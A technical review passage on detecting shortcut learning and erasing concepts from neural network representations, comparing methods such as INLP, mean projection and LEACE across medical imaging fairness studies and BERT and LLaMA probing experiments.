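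For acne, the ordinary network encoded age strongly and was very unfair, with performance changing by up to 53% per decade of age, but the correlation between the two was not significant. Brown and colleagues conclude that the unfairness does not seem to come from a shortcut, and suggest that acne may look different in older patients or that there may be too few examples of it.

But the −0.177 for acne is very close to the −0.224 for effusion, which they count as a shortcut in the original X-rays. The p-values imply roughly 100 networks for acne and 115 for effusion. The approximate 95% ranges are then −0.36 to 0.02 and −0.39 to −0.04, which overlap almost completely. The data cannot establish that one network uses a shortcut and the other does not, though they suggest that age explains little of the variation in fairness for acne.

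Brown and colleagues caution that the test is unreliable unless the weights vary the amount of age information widely. In simulated data, the random seed alone could change that amount a great deal. Small groups of patients can also make the fairness measure too noisy to use. They also note that the test detects a shortcut but does not measure how much harm it does, and that finding one does not rule out other causes of unfairness.

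Damage to the network's overall performance could also produce a correlation, because a network that detects the condition badly in everyone may look fair. Brown and colleagues reduce this risk by excluding networks with an AUROC below 0.8 and by plotting accuracy alongside fairness. They also need both measures because they define a shortcut as an influence of age that affects fairness without considerably improving performance.

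### New hospitals and more recent work

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,456 networks trained on one hospital's chest X-rays, with different tasks, training methods and settings. The more accurately a probe could read age, race or sex from a network, the larger the network's gaps in error rates between groups tended to be. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.82 for five combinations of task and attribute.

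This differs from Brown and colleagues' finding that readable age information is a poor guide to fairness. However, Brown and colleagues compared networks trained on datasets that varied in how useful age was for the task, while Yang and colleagues compared networks trained on the same data with different settings. Changing a setting such as the learning rate affects much more than a network's demographic information, so Yang and colleagues' correlations are weaker evidence of cause than a graded experiment would be.

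Several methods, including adversarial suppression, reduced the gaps at the original hospital with little loss of accuracy, but the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, fairness at the original hospital correlated negatively with fairness elsewhere in five, and only weakly positively in three more. A network trained on another collection had almost equal false-positive rates for men and women on that collection. On the new images, its false-positive rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points.

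Yang and colleagues found that, averaged over 42 settings, choosing the network with the least readable demographic information gave fairer results at new hospitals than choosing the network that was fairest at the training hospital. They report a p-value of about $10^{-93}$, but the rank test they used cannot give a p-value below about $10^{-24}$ for two groups of 42 values. The figure must therefore come from their 1,000 bootstrap resamples, and it greatly overstates the certainty. The result still suggests a practical use for the probe axis, since a graded experiment produces a range of networks to choose from.

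Parikh, Petersen and colleagues argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) that removing all group information can itself be unfair. Suppose that 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease. A predictor using a representation with no group information gives both groups the same share of positive predictions, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence, here 20 percentage points.

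They tested this with a method that removes information more thoroughly than adversarial training. On an income prediction dataset, a probe's score for group membership fell from 0.93 to 0.58. The AUROC on the target task fell from 0.89 to 0.79, and the gap in error rates between groups grew from 0.28 to 0.40. When they instead removed group information separately within each outcome class, the gap shrank to 0.08 and the AUROC was 0.86.

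Parikh and colleagues suspect that suppression helped in earlier studies because it had failed to remove the information. That fits the block towers, where performance improved although local stability was fully recoverable. It also means that performance may rise with partial suppression and then fall near the end of the axis, as removal becomes complete. Rotation avoids the prevalence problem because it is independent of class, but shared features could still bend its curve.

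*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists shortcut testing among several newer methods that try to distinguish between encoding an attribute and relying on it. It also cites work on artificial brain scans in which a network encoded some signals without using them for its main task.

The measure on the horizontal axis also needs testing. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines 20 methods for detecting shortcuts in representations and tests 12 of them on artificial data. Three gave a positive result every time, even when the data contained no shortcut. On real chest X-rays, six to eight of 13 methods flagged sex as a shortcut, but without those three, only three to five of ten did. The shuffled-label control would also catch such false positives in a graded experiment.

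### What each pattern of results allows

The table lists the possible combinations of results from adding and removing label information. It assumes that a fresh probe has confirmed both changes, except where a failed manipulation is listed as a possible explanation. "Helps" and "hurts" refer to performance on the target task, or to fairness if that is the outcome being measured. Results can also change with the test data. For example, promoting local stability helped slightly on easy towers and hurt on hard ones.

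| Adding the label | Removing the label | Possible readings | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Hurts | The information is useful, as Wang and colleagues argue for rotation; or extra supervision helps and adversarial training does general damage | Add and suppress an irrelevant label |
| Hurts | Helps | The label is a misleading cue, as on hard block towers; or it competes with better features | Test where the cue no longer matches the target |
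| Helps | Helps | Both losses regularise the network, as may have happened with skin lesions; or the relation is U-shaped | Try more weights and an irrelevant label |
| Hurts | Hurts | The baseline already has a suitable amount of information; or both losses interfere with training | Try smaller weights |
| Helps | No change | The baseline lacked useful information; or other cues replace what suppression removes | Remove the other cues as well |
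| No change | Hurts | The baseline already had all the useful information; or accuracy was near its ceiling and suppression did general damage | Use a harder test and suppress an irrelevant label |
| Hurts | No change | The baseline made little use of a misleading cue; or the added loss took up capacity | Add an irrelevant label and try a wider encoder |
| No change | Helps | The baseline already relied fully on a misleading cue; or suppression acts as regularisation | Suppress an irrelevant label |
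| No change | No change | The label is irrelevant or replaceable; the changes were too small, as they may have been for speech; or opposite effects cancel | Widen the range of probe scores and state the largest effect the data allow |

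## Erasing a label from a model that is already trained

A graded experiment trains a new network at each weight. To find out what a single trained network relies on, researchers can instead freeze its parameters and remove the label information from the representation passed to the later layers. Because those layers are frozen, they cannot learn a substitute for the missing information.

### Projecting out the directions that predict the label

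A linear classifier scores a representation by a weighted sum of its numbers, and the weights define a direction. Projecting out that direction means removing each representation's component along it. All representations then get the same score, so the classifier can't tell them apart. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used this step repeatedly in a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict the label, project out its direction, train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

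Suppose an encoder produces two numbers per picture, and a trained head classifies the picture as upright if the first number is positive and upside down if it is negative. The table shows how three erasure methods change these numbers for four equally common kinds of picture. The last two columns show the highest accuracy a linear classifier can reach in predicting the class, and how often the unchanged head still gets the orientation right.

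| Representation | Upright horse | Upside-down horse | Upright truck | Upside-down truck | Class | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 2) | (−1, −2) | (1, 2) | (−3, −2) | 100% | 100% |
| INLP, round 1 | (2.5, 2.5) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (−2.5, −2.5) | 75% | 100% |
| INLP, round 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Mean projection | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 50% | 50% |
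| LEACE | (2, 2) | (−2, −2) | (2, 2) | (−2, −2) | 50% | 100% |

The first number minus the second is 1 for every horse and −1 for every truck, so the first INLP classifier uses the direction (1, −1). Projecting it out replaces both numbers with their average. This average still tends to be higher for horses than for trucks, so a second classifier can beat guessing. Removing that classifier's direction too sets both numbers to zero. The head's accuracy then falls to 50%, although it never needed the class.

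*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) tested mean projection, which removes the direction between the class averages in one step. Horses average (1, 0) and trucks (−1, 0), so mean projection deletes the first number. The second number still shows the orientation, which a newly trained head would use but the frozen head doesn't.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average representation. The result holds for convex losses, which include cross-entropy. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change:

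$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. In the example, LEACE subtracts 1 from the first number for horses and adds 1 for trucks. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 5 for mean projection and 9 for two rounds of INLP. The head keeps its 100% accuracy, as it should, because it does not use the class.

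With ten classes, LEACE removes at most nine directions. If the features already have equal variance and no correlation, the rescaling does nothing and LEACE becomes a plain projection. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that a method for steering generative models away from a concept amounts to the same operation.

### What BERT loses without grammar

In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase six properties from BERT's final representations, which have 768 numbers per word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as INLP had removed. Before erasure, BERT predicted words that were in its input with about 94% accuracy.

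| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (such as subject) | 76.00% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50% | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Type of name (such as person or place) | 93.53% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
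| Start of phrase | 85.12% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| End of phrase | 83.09% | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% |

Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure (magnitude about 0.09, p = 0.87), but six points are far too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Properties that had more directions removed also always had larger drops, so the drops partly measure how much INLP removed. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking the properties by importance.

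In a second control, the researchers added the true label back to each edited representation and trained a new output layer. Word accuracy returned to at least 92% for five properties but only to 73.78% for grammatical relations, so in that case INLP had also removed other useful information.

The pattern of errors is more convincing than the overall drops. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82.29% to 16.64%. Random removal left it at 83.53%. Accuracy on nouns fell much less, from 42.91% to 34.26%. After the erasure, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" where the text had "and", "of" and "a", as one would expect from a model without part-of-speech information.

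### Smaller edits, smaller effects

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. All three erasure methods brought probe accuracy close to that of guessing the most common label, but they damaged the model by very different amounts. The table shows word accuracy after erasure, with the result of erasing the same number of random directions in brackets. The unedited model scored 94.12%.

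| Property erased | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.74% (4.67%) | 79.49% (93.98%) | 86.82% (93.71%) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60% (4.86%) | 65.39% (93.85%) | 70.96% (94.01%) |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95% (90.21%) | 86.87% (94.05%) | 90.18% (93.95%) |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less harm than random removal, so the INLP results are no evidence that BERT uses those properties. LEACE always did more harm than random removal, but its effects were much smaller than INLP's. Erasing grammatical relations with LEACE lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, compared with 85.4 with INLP, and erasing fine-grained part of speech had the largest effect. Restoring the true labels after LEACE raised accuracy above 96% in every case.

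Removing random directions controls for the number of directions removed, but not for how much the removal changes the representations. In the version with hidden words, removing 45 random directions left the representations with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals, while using LEACE to erase fine part of speech, which also removed 45 directions, left a similarity of 0.86. A fairer control would remove random directions that change the representations as much as LEACE does. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also report only one run per setting, though the LEACE effect on fine part of speech is too large for this to matter much.

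The erasure method also affects the layer at which a property seems to matter most. Belrose and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one BERT layer at a time. INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE, which removed 17, had its largest effect at layer 11.

They then used LEACE to erase part of speech at every layer of larger language models, fitting each layer's edit after applying the edits to earlier layers. For LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. SAL, a linear method that ignores correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24, so anyone using SAL alone would have greatly overestimated the importance of part of speech.

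Even LEACE probably overestimates how much part-of-speech information helps some models. It raised the loss of Pythia 12B from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model retrained without part-of-speech information could at least learn those frequencies. The frozen model was not retrained to adjust to the edit, so some of its loss probably comes from the disruption the edit caused.

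### Completeness and selectivity

An ideal erasure is complete, meaning that the label is gone, and selective, meaning that other information is intact. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned both into scores from 0 to 1. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between two probability distributions, half the sum of their absolute differences. For a label with $k$ values,

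$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\, d(p_{\text{after}}, \text{uniform}), \qquad \text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{d(q_{\text{after}}, q_{\text{before}})}{m}.$$

Here $p$ is a probe's prediction of the erased label, $q$ is a probe's prediction of some other property, and $m$ is the largest possible change in $q$. Suppose that after erasure a probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 and "plural" 0.1. The distance from an even split is 0.4, so completeness is 0.2. If the probabilities for the other property move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.1 and $m$ is 0.8, so selectivity is 0.875.

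Canby and colleagues tested BERT on choosing a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "the boy with the keys". They edited the subject's grammatical number in BERT's representation and checked whether the other noun's number could still be read from it. In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the representation toward the opposite label, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

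This comparison makes erasure look worse than it should. The target for erasure is an even split, but about 70% of the subjects were singular, so a probe that had no information about the sentence and fell back on that base rate would get a completeness of only 0.60. The probes were also never trained on edited representations. Canby and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that the frozen model wasn't either. That is reasonable for testing what the model can still use, but a new probe trained on the edited representations would better test whether the information is gone.

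*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. All four of its methods flip the label, so the results are only weak evidence about erasure itself. FGSM and PGD shift the representation until a probe predicts the opposite label. The paper's own method, HDMI, uses no probe and shifts the representation to favour the other form of the verb. The table gives results for verb agreement in sentences from Wikipedia.

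| Method | Llama: completeness | Llama: selectivity | Pythia: completeness | Pythia: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

HDMI has the best balance on both models. But it works by changing the model's answer directly, so a changed answer would not show that the model relies on the subject's number. The older methods perform so differently on the two models that researchers should measure both scores for each model they study. These figures also need some care, since the appendix gives PGD the same scores on Pythia as on Llama, 0.54 and 0.41.

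### A readable tag that the model does not use

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows what erasure can add to a probe. The researchers gave language models texts with instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" and then asked what a box contained. In CodeLlama-13B, probes could detect an object's removal using the representation of either the object's name or the box number, but they were more accurate with the box number.

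Tang and colleagues then projected the probe's directions out of one of these representations, one layer at a time. This had no effect at the box number, but at the object's name in the earlier layers it made the model list the removed object again. The model seems to mark the jar as removed everywhere, whichever box the instruction mentions.

If that conclusion is right, an unedited model that reads an instruction to remove a hat from Box 0, when the hat is in Box 3, should wrongly leave the hat out of Box 3. CodeLlama-13B did so in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the mark at the object's name, at the best layer, corrected 66% of these errors in CodeLlama-13B and 59% in Llama-3.1-70B. These corrections are stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because general damage to the representation would be unlikely to produce correct answers.

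### Objections and replies

Erasing a label also alters features that are correlated with it. In the invented collection, 80% of ships and 20% of trucks have a blue background. Suppose one number in the representation gives the class exactly, and another is 1 for a blue background and 0 otherwise. LEACE makes the first number constant. It equalises the second number's average across the two classes by subtracting 0.3 for ships and adding 0.3 for trucks. Blue backgrounds now have values of 0.7 or 1.3 and other backgrounds −0.3 or 0.3, so a head with a threshold of 0.5 can still distinguish blue backgrounds from others.

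But the same threshold still guesses the class with 80% accuracy after erasure, and a nonlinear probe can identify it perfectly from the four values. LEACE's guarantee covers average loss, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that AUROC can stay above chance when the class averages are equal. It also describes a variant called SPLINCE, which partly protects the target's features by preserving the covariance between the representation and the target label.

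Nonlinear traces can be large. Ravfogel and colleagues found that 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors cut a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Such traces matter more in the middle of a network than just before a linear output layer, which cannot use most of them. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers came within about 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy.

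Nonlinear erasure is an alternative to editing every layer. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of a nonlinear probe to decide how to change each representation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful edits may be more complete but do more collateral damage. Canby and colleagues' results support this for the last layer of BERT, where nonlinear methods of flipping the label had selectivities of only 0.37 to 0.40, but in layers 1 to 9 those methods gave the best balance of completeness and selectivity. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without doing damage, because a representation could in principle hold the label in encrypted form.

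The hardest objection to answer seems to be that an edited representation may be unlike any the network has processed. LEACE moves all the upright pictures in the two-number example to (2, 2), where no real picture lay. Canby and colleagues point out that English has no noun without grammatical number, so no sentence corresponds to the erased representation. A frozen layer may produce poor output from such an input even if it never used the label.

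Flipping the label avoids part of this problem and gives a more specific prediction. In the crater illusion, if a network combines shading with class to judge which way up the picture is, changing "crater" to "dome" in its representation should reverse its answer. Damage to the representation would be more likely to cause scattered errors.

### When erasure and retraining agree

If the target task requires the class, a good network has to use it, and both tests should show a drop. Neither test should show a drop if the class is irrelevant and the network ignores it. The table lists cases where the two tests may give different results.

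| Situation | Erasure from the frozen network | Retraining without the information |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses the class, but the sky would do as well | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| The network used the class in an earlier layer than the edited one, and no other cue would do | No change | Accuracy falls |
| The later layers cannot handle the edited representation | Accuracy falls | No change |
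| Adversarial training damages other features | No change | Accuracy falls |

If training a new head on the edited representations restores accuracy, they still contained enough information for the task, but the old head could not use it. A new head may also recover the erased label. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. With the original classifier, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions narrowed from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. LEACE had made the average representation the same for men and women across all biographies, but differences could remain within each profession.

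Wang and colleagues only retrained their networks. Erasing object class from an ordinary rotation network would test directly whether the network relies on it. The erasure should be tried at several depths, because the network may use the class only in its middle layers. The controls at each depth should include random edits of the same size and erasure of an irrelevant label with ten values, such as the random tint.
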